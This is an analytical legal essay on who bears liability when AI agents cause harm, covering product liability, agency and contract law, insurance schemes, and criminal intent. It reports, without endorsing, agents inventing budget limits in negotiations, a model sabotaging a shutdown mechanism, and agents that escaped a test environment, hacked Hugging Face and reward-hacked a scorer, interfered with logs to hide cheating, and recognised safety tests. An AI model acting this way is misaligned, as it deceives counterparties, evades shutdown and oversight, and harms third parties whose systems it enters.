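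Where a claimant faces exceptional difficulty in proving a defect, the defendant could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50 percent of the loss, or take on the burden of proving that there was no defect. Suppose a patient's loss is £100,000 and causation is not in dispute. Accepting costs the manufacturer about £50,000, while contesting costs, on average, £100,000 multiplied by its chance of losing. Legal costs aside, the manufacturer should contest only if it thinks it is more likely than not to win. A manufacturer with good records would know its chances much better than the patient.

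Legal 500 notes that the Commission does not propose a presumption of causation like the one in the Directive, though it has asked for views on the subject.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed another directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid concern about over-regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

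The patient can therefore use the new evidence rules when suing the manufacturer, but not when suing an owner for negligence in ignoring complaints from floor 34. National law governs the negligence claim.

### Objections to strict liability

Manufacturers complain that strict liability makes new products more expensive or keeps them off the market. At the Bundestag hearing, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the bill went further than EU law required and lacked safeguards for trade secrets. He thought this could raise prices and harm Germany as a place to do business. Parliament later added an expert review procedure to protect trade secrets, which met part of his objection.

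Computer Weekly cites a survey in which 53 percent of German companies named legal obstacles and uncertainty as the greatest barrier to using AI. This is a stronger reason to clarify the law than to reject strict liability, since under strict liability a manufacturer at least knows in advance that it will pay for defects.

Marks & Clerk describe the usual argument for strict liability, that manufacturers can insure against losses or spread them over their customers, while an injured person usually can't. In the earlier example of Learned Hand's formula, the tower's expected loss was £20,000 a year. At 5,000 dispatches a day, that is about a penny per dispatch before insurance and legal costs. Spreading losses works less well if one faulty update strands people in a hundred towers on the same morning. The Directive also does not allow countries to cap the manufacturer's liability.

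Strict liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to ask whether learning after release is worth its cost. Because it has to pay even for defects it took reasonable care to avoid, it may decide to freeze the controller. Little is lost if learning in use saves passengers only a second or two, although critics would count this as lost innovation.

A more serious objection is that nobody can insure sensibly against an unknowable risk. The development-risk defence in Article 11 covers such cases by exempting a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, and it applies for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that receives data from the lifts every day will find it hard to show that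 the long waits could not have been discovered.

The defence may be weaker still if a manufacturer loses it whenever the general kind of defect was already known. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), the English High Court rejected the defence for blood infected with hepatitis C because experts knew that some bags carried the virus, even though no test at the time could find it in a particular bag. Researchers have already described reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, so on this reasoning the manufacturer of a learning controller could seldom rely on the defence, even if nobody could have found the particular mistake beforehand.

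People who want stronger protection for victims object to the defence. According to Marks & Clerk, the British regime was partly a response to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Its manufacturer might well have tried to use this defence. The Law Commission nevertheless proposes to keep the defence. Under Article 18 of the Directive, a member state may remove it for specific kinds of product if that is proportionate and serves a public interest. A member state could therefore make manufacturers of learning lifts pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

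## Attributing the agent's acts to a person or company

A product claim requires a defect, and a negligence claim requires carelessness. If the patient on floor 34 can prove neither, they would need a rule that makes one party liable for another's act. The law has long had such rules for the acts of people, and several proposals would apply the same or similar rules to software.

### Authority and employment

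In agency law, one person (the principal) authorises another (the legal agent) to act for them, and the legal agent's contracts then bind the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), this relationship arises only if both sides agree to it and the legal agent acts under the principal's control.

Authority can be actual or apparent. A legal agent has actual authority to do an act when she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to do it. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Suppose the tower's owner promotes a clerk to head of purchasing but privately forbids her to spend more than $1,000. A supplier who knows only her title can probably hold the owner to a larger order.

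Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs even if they chose and supervised those employees well. English courts require a relationship of employment, or something very like it, and a close connection between the wrong and the work. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge. A controller that sends a lift to the lobby is doing what its owner installed it to do, so if the controller were an employee, the patient would have a strong argument that the wrong was closely connected to its work.

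But a controller owes nobody a duty, so it cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. This fits the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view. Software also cannot agree to act for anyone, and it has no money. If the clerk placed an order with neither kind of authority, the supplier could sue her for claiming authority she lacked, but it would have nobody in her position to sue if a program placed the order.

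Apparent authority is easier to apply to an AI agent, because it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed. The company that supplies the software can also be a legal agent, since it can consent and pay damages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Mobley v Workday, in which a Californian federal court allowed a claim to proceed that the supplier of an AI program for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's legal agent.

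### Contracts made by software

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), an American model law, offers a way around the problem of consent. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, and its drafters regarded such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In their comments, the drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left it to courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

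Section 14 contains three rules. The first is that two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). The second is that a program and a person can form one, for example when the person clicks a button she is free not to click, with reason to know that it will complete the deal. The third is that ordinary law determines the contract's terms (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*).

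Suppose the tower stands in Boston, and its owner tells a purchasing agent to order 10 door sensors at $80 each. The agent orders 1,000, and the supplier's program accepts at once, so the bill is $80,000 instead of $800.

Under section 14, it doesn't matter that nobody at either company looked at the order. The owner will argue that it authorised only ten, but that instruction was private. The outcome depends mainly on what the supplier knew and what the two companies had agreed beforehand.

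| Further facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The owner's account has placed orders of this size before | the owner must honour the order |
| The owner had told the supplier that the agent could spend no more than $1,000 | the owner can refuse the order |
| The supplier's staff noticed that the order was a hundred times the usual size and shipped it anyway | the owner can probably cancel for mistake |
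| Both companies had agreed to confirm large orders by code, the owner followed the procedure, and the supplier skipped a step that would have caught the error | the owner can cancel under section 10 of the Act |

Section 10 also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, if the program gives no chance to correct it and the person acts promptly. This could help a caretaker who typed two extra zeros, but not the owner here, whose own program made the error.

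Even if the order binds the owner, refusing delivery may cost much less than $80,000. If the owner keeps ten sensors and the supplier resells the other 990 at $60 each, the supplier's basic loss is 990 × $20, or $19,800. The owner might try to recover this from the agent's developer, but the developer's contract probably caps the amount.

It is harder to establish what the supplier knew if no human there saw the order. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote his program, and refused to undo the trades for mistake. That program followed fixed rules, but no one chooses a learned policy's rule for accepting an order, so a court might have to ask what the deployer knew about how the agent tended to behave.

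Agents can also mislead the other side. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) had AI agents negotiate contracts in 100 sessions without giving them tactics or templates. Every session ended in agreement, but the agents regularly invented budget limits and costs. The evidence is preliminary because an AI coding tool designed the experiment, ran it and first evaluated the results, with little human guidance. The behaviour is plausible, though, because an agent rewarded only for a low price is not rewarded for being honest with a supplier. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the related criticism that computer science has neglected loyalty and third parties' interests, both central to agency law.

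### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Contract law helps people who deal with an agent, but the patient never made a contract with the controller. A legislature can decide in advance who will be legally responsible to strangers like the patient. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars on roads in Great Britain.

Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is generally responsible for keeping the vehicle to the required standard. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation and enough money. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend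 or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

The "user-in-charge" is a person who sits where she could take the controls. While the car is driving itself, she generally commits no offence, such as speeding, through the way it drives. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving once the time allowed runs out. On journeys that need no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle, and the people inside are only passengers.

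The protection does not cover a person who has to monitor the car so that they can intervene immediately, because under the Act's definition, a car that needs such monitoring is not driving itself. A test operator like the one in Uber's car in Tempe would therefore probably still count as the driver.

An injured pedestrian gets compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays without proof that anyone was at fault or that the car was defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The pedestrian therefore doesn't need to obtain the software's records or hire an expert, both of which the insurer can afford to do.

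The government has aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

The model would suit lifts fairly well, because a lift stays in one place, has an identifiable owner and does one job that an inspector can test. A law could make the manufacturer responsible for the learned controller. It could also protect the caretaker from blame for waits on floor 34 until an alarm had sounded and left enough time to act. The model suits a general-purpose agent much less well, because nobody can write a test for every task a user might set. Open-source agents are also harder to regulate than cars on British roads, because anyone can copy them and run them on rented computers abroad. Legislators could still apply the model to particular uses, such as agents that trade shares.

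### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay think that existing law contains most of what courts need. They call AI systems phantom agents because these systems act in ways that matter legally but cannot bear responsibility themselves. They propose separating three questions that people often treat as one: whether an AI system is a legal person, to whom the law should attribute its conduct, and how society should manage the remaining risk. They answer no to the first and rely on agency law, employers' liability and the rules on companies to answer the second.

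They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's actions went beyond what people had directed.
- Goal persistence: whether it kept adapting to obstacles in pursuit of an objective.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its design led people to trust it.
- Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
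- Deployment context: whether it worked in a dangerous field or with vulnerable people.

The tower's controller would score low on initiative, since it only chooses lifts, but fairly high on opacity. A purchasing agent that invented a budget limit would score higher on initiative and reliance. Gervais and Nay do not say how to weigh the factors, which, according to Mondaq, are not a recognised legal test. Opacity is also an odd sign of intention, because a broken machine can be opaque without pursuing a goal. It is a better reason to make the defendant explain the system, as Gervais and Nay also suggest.

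Their account is strongest in contract law, where the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act supports it. In a claim for injury, it requires courts to extend employers' liability to something that cannot commit a wrong, and English courts may well refuse. It also leaves open which company is the principal. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, those who build the system into a larger product, and users, according to what each controlled. This is sensible, but the patient would have to argue over that division in court after the injury.

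### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center base their model on medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how much risk each poses and whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
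|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave wrong legal advice | fox: an open-source model that thousands of people copy and modify |
| Higher risk | pit bull: a system that ranks patients in an emergency room | wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

Under Weinstock's scheme, owners would be responsible for agents classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls, and pit bulls would be regulated more closely. The law would mostly tolerate foxes but could still hold their creators liable for malice or extreme carelessness. Regulation would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that state an agent's owner, permissions and abilities.

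Modern animal law shows how this could help the patient. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. The keeper of any other animal can be strictly liable if the keeper knew of the trait that caused the harm. By analogy, the tower's owner would be liable for harm the controller caused once complaints had revealed that it tended to neglect floor 34, even if the owner had then taken reasonable care. Gervais and Nay like the comparison because courts can decide who is liable for a dog bite without deciding what the dog intended. They add that people design software but not dogs, so it is fairer to trace an agent's conduct back to its makers.

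The categories can be hard to apply. The tower's controller seems to fit the Pomeranian category until someone on floor 34 falls ill. Harvard Magazine treats the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, as one version of the wolf scenario. But those agents still belonged to OpenAI, even if it had lost control of them. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the company on 16 November over that attack and other alleged ones. The state claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

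### Compulsory insurance

Gervais and Nay would add compulsory insurance or a compensation fund where a victim cannot realistically prove fault. Weinstock also suggests insurance pools paid for by the industry. Motor insurance is the obvious model. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is liable, so it cannot by itself solve the patient's problem. Parliament avoided this difficulty for self-driving cars by making the insurer directly liable.

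Whether insurance prevents harm depends on how insurers set their prices. In the earlier example, an alarm costing £5,000 a year cut the tower's expected loss from £20,000 to £4,000. If an insurer charges each tower its own expected loss, an owner who installs the alarm saves £16,000 a year in premiums. If the insurer charges every tower the same price, the owner saves nothing in premiums and may not install one. For a new kind of agent, insurers have few past losses to base a price on, and a controller that learns in use may change before the policy is renewed.

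Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would hinder the use of agents unless deployers had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

### Electronic persons

In a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a special legal status for robots. Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause.

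In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts opposed legal personality for AI systems, and the European Commission did not propose it. The European Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it declared that AI systems have no legal personality and that the law did not need to grant it.

An article in Communications of the ACM argues that treating a sophisticated program as a legal agent would protect the people who use it and deal with it, because courts could then apply the whole of agency law. *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against personhood, notes that supporters of some legal standing for software, such as Lawrence Solum, rely on comparisons with companies and with a 1972 argument for giving legal rights to trees and rivers. Companies show that a legal person needs no mind, but they normally have assets and human managers, which a lift controller does not.

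Gervais and Nay also report Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger's argument that personhood is only a bundle of legal rules, so an electronic person might be able to own property and be sued but have no right to vote or to go on existing. This weakens the objection that personhood would give machines human dignity, but it does not answer the more practical objection, which Joanna Bryson and others raised in 2017, that people could use electronic persons to escape liability. If the tower's controller were a person with £15,000 in its account, the patient would recover 15 percent of the £100,000 claim, and the manufacturer would have a new argument that it was not responsible.

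Gervais and Nay point out that the law of several American states already allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

### Which agent acted

All of these schemes require identifying the agent before anyone can be held responsible for it. A court can usually tell which dog bit a child, but an AI agent is harder to identify because it may run as several copies at once, be updated overnight and disappear when its task is finished.

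Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which determines which copies, versions and runs together count as one agent with one coherent set of goals. Suppose three copies of the purchasing agent share the owner's account, and one of them orders the 1,000 sensors after an update. Thin identity is enough to bill the owner, while thick identity would settle whether to restrict that copy, all three, or every agent running the new version.

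An agent's acts can be hard to attribute to a person or company for six reasons. Agents can split into swarms, work with models from other companies, have their parts replaced one at a time, disappear within minutes, and copy themselves. Observers also cannot read an agent's goals from its parameters. Two copies with identical parameters may have different goals if their instructions differ, so counting parameters or programs is not enough to tell agents apart.

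Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that an agent's view of the question can affect its conduct. Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial tests. In further tests, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The increase came from changing the prompt, so it is weak evidence of any lasting goal.

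Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would record its owners. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents. An act would legally be the A-corp's if, and only if, it carried a valid permission. If the tower's purchasing agent had permission to spend up to $1,000, the supplier's program would check the registry and reject the $80,000 order, so neither company would need to argue about apparent authority.

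Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so an A-corp's managers would share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs. An A-corp whose managers chose badly would waste its assets and fail. The surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent and take care to avoid liability.

The registry seems more promising than this prediction. A fine can change an agent's conduct only if it affects the agent's choices. The Amsterdam controller does not observe money and hardly looks an hour ahead, while a judgment might come two years later. A language-model agent could read about the fine, but experiments would have to show whether it would then take more care. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation in which users can test how models respond to legal penalties, but it falls short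 of a working economy of A-corps.

They would also give A-corp owners limited liability, so a victim could normally collect only from the A-corp's assets. They argue that courts could still hold owners liable if they put in too little money or acted wrongfully themselves, and that legislators could remove the limit if it proved too generous. They concede that voluntary registration would not be enough, since accident victims never choose whom they deal with and dishonest operators prefer to stay hidden, so they would require agents to register and businesses to check registration.

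Blycha and colleagues argue that present technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a registry that would list agents as legal objects rather than legal persons, each tied to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against its legal limits as it happened. This would achieve thin identity without placing a company with limited assets between the victim and the owner.

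### Four tests

| Option | Does the victim get paid? | Does the party able to prevent harm bear the cost? | Is the rule clear beforehand? | Can people evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the act to the deployer | yes, if the deployer has the money | partly, since the developer may pay nothing | yes for contracts, less so for injuries | yes, by deploying through a company with few assets |
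| Name a responsible company in advance, with the insurer paying first | yes | mostly, if the insurer recovers its money | yes | difficult for cars and lifts, easier for software run from abroad |
| Make the keeper liable, as for animals | yes, if the keeper has the money | yes for the keeper's choices, less so for the design | only if the categories are clear | yes, by hiding who the keeper is |
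| Require liability insurance | yes, up to the policy limit, once somebody is liable | only if premiums reflect precautions | yes about who must insure | yes, by operating uninsured |
| Create an electronic person or A-corp | only up to its assets, unless its owners must also pay | doubtful | yes, if registration is compulsory | yes, by keeping its assets low |

The second option works best for the tower. The patient would receive compensation without having to explain how the controller works, and the insurer could afford to examine the log and pursue the manufacturer. The main drawback is the cost of an authorisation scheme, which may not be justified for lifts if long waits seldom injure anyone.

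Attributing the purchasing agent's acts to its deployer already works reasonably well. The deployer can set a spending limit, tell the supplier about it, and choose whether to use the agent at all. California's AB 316 supports this approach by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

None of the options works well for an agent that nobody can trace to a person or company. A compensation fund could pay the agent's victims, but the money would come from operators who had registered and insured their own agents and could not have prevented the harm.

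## Offences and claims that require intent

Treating an agent's act as a company's own act may not be enough to hold the company liable, because most serious crimes and some civil claims, such as fraud, also require a particular state of mind. The patient on floor 34 can sue for carelessness without proving that anybody meant harm, but a prosecutor who charges an agent's break-in as criminal hacking usually has to show that a person or company intended it.

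### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Many American states base their criminal law on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under the Code, a person causes a result purposely if they consciously aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. They are reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. They are negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Lawyers generally use "intent" to mean purpose, and sometimes knowledge as well.

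A manager at the tower acts purposely if they set the controller to ignore floor 34 because they want the executive to miss a meeting. They act knowingly if they only want fast service in the lobby but are sure the setting will leave floor 34 without a lift all morning. An owner may be reckless if they have heard that the controller sometimes strands people and leave it running to save the cost of a repair. A developer who never thought about long waits is at most negligent.

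If the controller learns by itself to ignore floor 34, the owner's and the developer's states of mind concern earlier and more general matters, such as whether to release the product. The intent or knowledge required for an offence must usually relate to a particular act. Recklessness fits this situation better, because a person can be aware of a risk without knowing when or how the harm will happen.

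The line between knowledge and recklessness is harder to draw when an agent runs many times. Suppose a company knows that one run in 100 ends in a break-in, and it starts 1,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

The company is practically certain that a break-in will happen, though it can't say which run will cause it. Criminal lawyers are generally reluctant to treat this as knowledge. A firm that builds a long tunnel may be almost sure that somebody will die during construction, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing that person. The comparison is imperfect because tunnel workers accept some danger, unlike the owner of a hacked computer.

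A company's knowledge is also spread among its staff. In United States v Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. If one engineer knew what an agent could do and another knew what it had started doing, a prosecutor might argue that the company knew both. But combining employees' knowledge does not give the company a purpose that none of them had.

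### Two intrusions in 2026

One of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists an Australian government website with health information among the agents' targets and reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity.

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to data behind an access control, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Liability would therefore depend partly on whether the files were protected or merely unlisted. The Code also lets a court find that a company had the necessary intention because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, which could help a prosecutor who cannot identify a guilty individual. But the rule applies where an employee, agent or officer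 of the company carried out the physical act, and "agent" presumably means a legal agent, so a program may not count.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the main test case in American law, although it involved hundreds of agents rather than the single agent considered elsewhere. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, report about 17,000 actions in under two days.

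After investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR inferred in August that their main purpose was to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the break-in was a means to a form of reward hacking. Painter also told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs.

An attempt to hide what happened is good evidence of a guilty mind in a human defendant. It is weaker evidence in this case because training that penalises detected cheating can teach an agent to avoid detection. The agent's attempt is also not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI intended. OpenAI described the conduct as "unexpected", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

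### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal anti-hacking law. Its most general offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allows, and obtaining information by doing so.

| Element | Application to the July intrusion |
|---|---|
| A protected computer | Easy to prove, since the Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet |
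| Access | The agents gained access, so a court would have to treat this as access by OpenAI |
| No authorisation | Easy to prove, since Hugging Face gave none |
| Intent | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked for the break-in |
| Information obtained | Probably easy to prove, since reading data is generally enough |

The second element may be easier to prove than it looks. Dickinson Wright point out that the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. If the agents were OpenAI's instruments, their access was OpenAI's access. But a person can use an instrument without intending everything it does, so their access alone does not settle the fourth element.

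Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors must also be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI did not identify its own models as the attackers until days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Another offence in the Act covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company might commit it by running a very capable model with its safeguards switched off and some connection to the outside. That is plausibly reckless, but in this offence recklessness applies only to the damage. The person must still have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, so proving that OpenAI ignored an obvious risk would not be enough.

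The older cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the access, even if he had not intended the damage. In Bowen v Porsche (2021), owners complained that a remote update had damaged their cars' systems, and the court found that they had adequately alleged intent. Porsche chose to send the update, just as Morris chose to release a program that would enter other people's computers, but OpenAI is not known to have made a comparable choice.

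Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations, illustrated here with the tower's purchasing agent. If the owner tells the agent to break into a supplier's system and copy the price list, the agent is a tool and the owner's intent is plain. If the owner knows that the agent can hack and asks for the lowest price by any means, a court would have to decide whether a break-in was so foreseeable that the owner knowingly took part in it. If the owner asks for ten door sensors and the agent breaks in unprompted, intent is very hard to prove, unless the owner had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls.

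In Global-Tech v SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court held that someone who believes a fact is highly probable, and deliberately avoids confirming it, can count as knowing it. This rule might cover an owner who turned off the agent's logs to avoid learning about break-ins, but it would not cover an owner who never suspected any.

Repeated incidents may also change what a company knows. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju, quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know this was possible. California alleges in its November lawsuit that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings before July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If proven, this would strongly support a claim of recklessness. It would give weaker support to a charge of intentional access, because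 a company can know that its agents sometimes break into systems without intending them to enter the one in question.

People who suffer losses of at least $5,000 can also bring a civil claim under the CFAA. They must prove a violation, including its mental element, but only on the balance of probabilities. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue. In September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which also generally requires knowing conduct. It wants an injunction against unauthorised access rather than damages. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

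### Acting for a user and acting unasked

Courts have considered an agent's access to a computer, but in a case where users had asked the agent to act. Perplexity's Comet browser could log in to customers' Amazon accounts with passwords they had given it and shop for them. Amazon sued under the CFAA and California law, alleging that Perplexity had continued this access after Amazon withdrew permission and tried to block the agent.

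A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to Alston & Bird, the court thought Amazon was likely to show that the access was unauthorised, even though customers had agreed to it. On 5 August 2026, however, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim. This was an early assessment of the claim's prospects, not a final judgment on the facts.

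Amazon v Perplexity was a dispute over permission. The customers had a right to use their own accounts and had delegated the task to the agent, but Amazon claimed it could still exclude the agent. Intent was easier to show, because the customers wanted the agent to enter their accounts and Perplexity had designed it to do so. At Hugging Face, nobody with a right of access had authorised the agents to use it, and nobody is known to have wanted them to enter. Perplexity's success on appeal is therefore little help to a developer whose agent acts unasked, though a prosecutor would find intent harder to prove in such a case.

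The distinction is less clear when an agent serves a user but exceeds the task. If the tower's owner gives the purchasing agent a password for a supplier's public catalogue, and the agent uses it to open the supplier's private contracts, the agent had permission to enter the supplier's system but perhaps not to open the contracts. A court would have to examine what the supplier allowed and what the owner had asked for.

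### Testing what an agent intended

Computer scientists have tried to define intention without assuming that a machine has a mind. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an intended outcome is part of the reason for an action. They ask whether the agent would have had reason to act differently if the outcome had been assured anyway.

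Let a be the agent's action, a′ an alternative, and O an outcome. In a simplified form, the agent acted in order to affect O if

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \le \max_{a' \ne a} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\, O = O_a]$$

Here u measures how good the result is by the agent's own standard, and O<sub>a</sub> is the outcome that action a would have produced. If some other action would have been at least as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, the agent acted at least partly to bring it about. The full definition can hold several outcomes fixed at once, because an agent with two sufficient reasons would still act the same way if only one of them disappeared.

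In the earlier example, the tower's controller sent a free lift to the lobby at 9:14. Suppose it had estimated the following losses of reward, with the lobby passengers' losses listed first and the patient's second.

| What is assured beforehand | Lift goes to the lobby | Lift goes to floor 34 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 + 8 = 13 | 15 + 2 = 17 | lobby |
| Prompt service for the lobby | 5 + 8 = 13 | 5 + 2 = 7 | floor 34 |
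| A long wait for the patient | 5 + 8 = 13 | 15 + 8 = 23 | lobby |

Serving the lobby was an intended outcome, because if another lift had been certain to serve it, the controller would have done better to send this one to floor 34. The controller would have made the same choice if the patient's wait had been certain, so the wait was a side effect.

A different controller could fail this test. Suppose ignoring floor 34 loses 6 points today but avoids losing 10 points later, because tenants there give up and take the stairs. If the tenants were going to give up anyway, ignoring them today would lose 6 points and gain nothing, so the controller would answer the call. This controller does intend to drive the tenants away. Both controllers may send the same lift to the same place, but if people had behaved in these two ways, a court would probably regard the second person's conduct as more serious.

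In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Hal Ashton (2022) draws more closely on criminal law. For direct intent, he requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the relevant circumstances, could foresee that its action would cause the result, and aimed at that result. He separately treats oblique intent, where the action has a harmful side effect that is almost certain. The usual example is a person who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die.

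Oblique intent could matter for floor 34. Even if the wait is a side effect, Ashton's approach might count it as intended if the controller had estimated that its choice would almost certainly leave someone waiting for half an hour. A controller that does not observe how long people have waited could not make that estimate. It would be odd if the developer were better off because it had given the controller less information, which is a reason not to let the company's liability depend on the agent's intention alone.

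It can also be hard to tell what an agent is pursuing. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is written down, but goal misgeneralisation can give it a policy that pursues something else. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) build on the 2018 definition and show how researchers can infer intentions from behaviour, including that of language models. Researchers guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent changes its behaviour. If they gave the CoinRun agent the coin at the start of each level and it still ran to the right-hand wall, getting the coin would not be its reason for running.

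A similar experiment could test METR's inference about the July attack. Researchers could rerun the agents in a simulation, tell half of them exactly how the scorer works, and compare how often each half attacks. If the informed agents attacked much less often, that would support the inference. The result would be less clear if the agents did not believe what they were told or recognised the simulation as a test. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, speaking at the same hearing as Painter, warned that models are getting better at recognising safety tests.

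The tests can show what the agent was pursuing, but even a clear result would not establish OpenAI's intent, because no general rule attributes the agent's purpose to the company. In the Los Angeles Times report, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company.

### Judging the people instead

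In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, companies might escape it by using software to do what a person could not lawfully do. Instead of searching for machine intent, they propose using objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law requires, regardless of what anyone was actually thinking.

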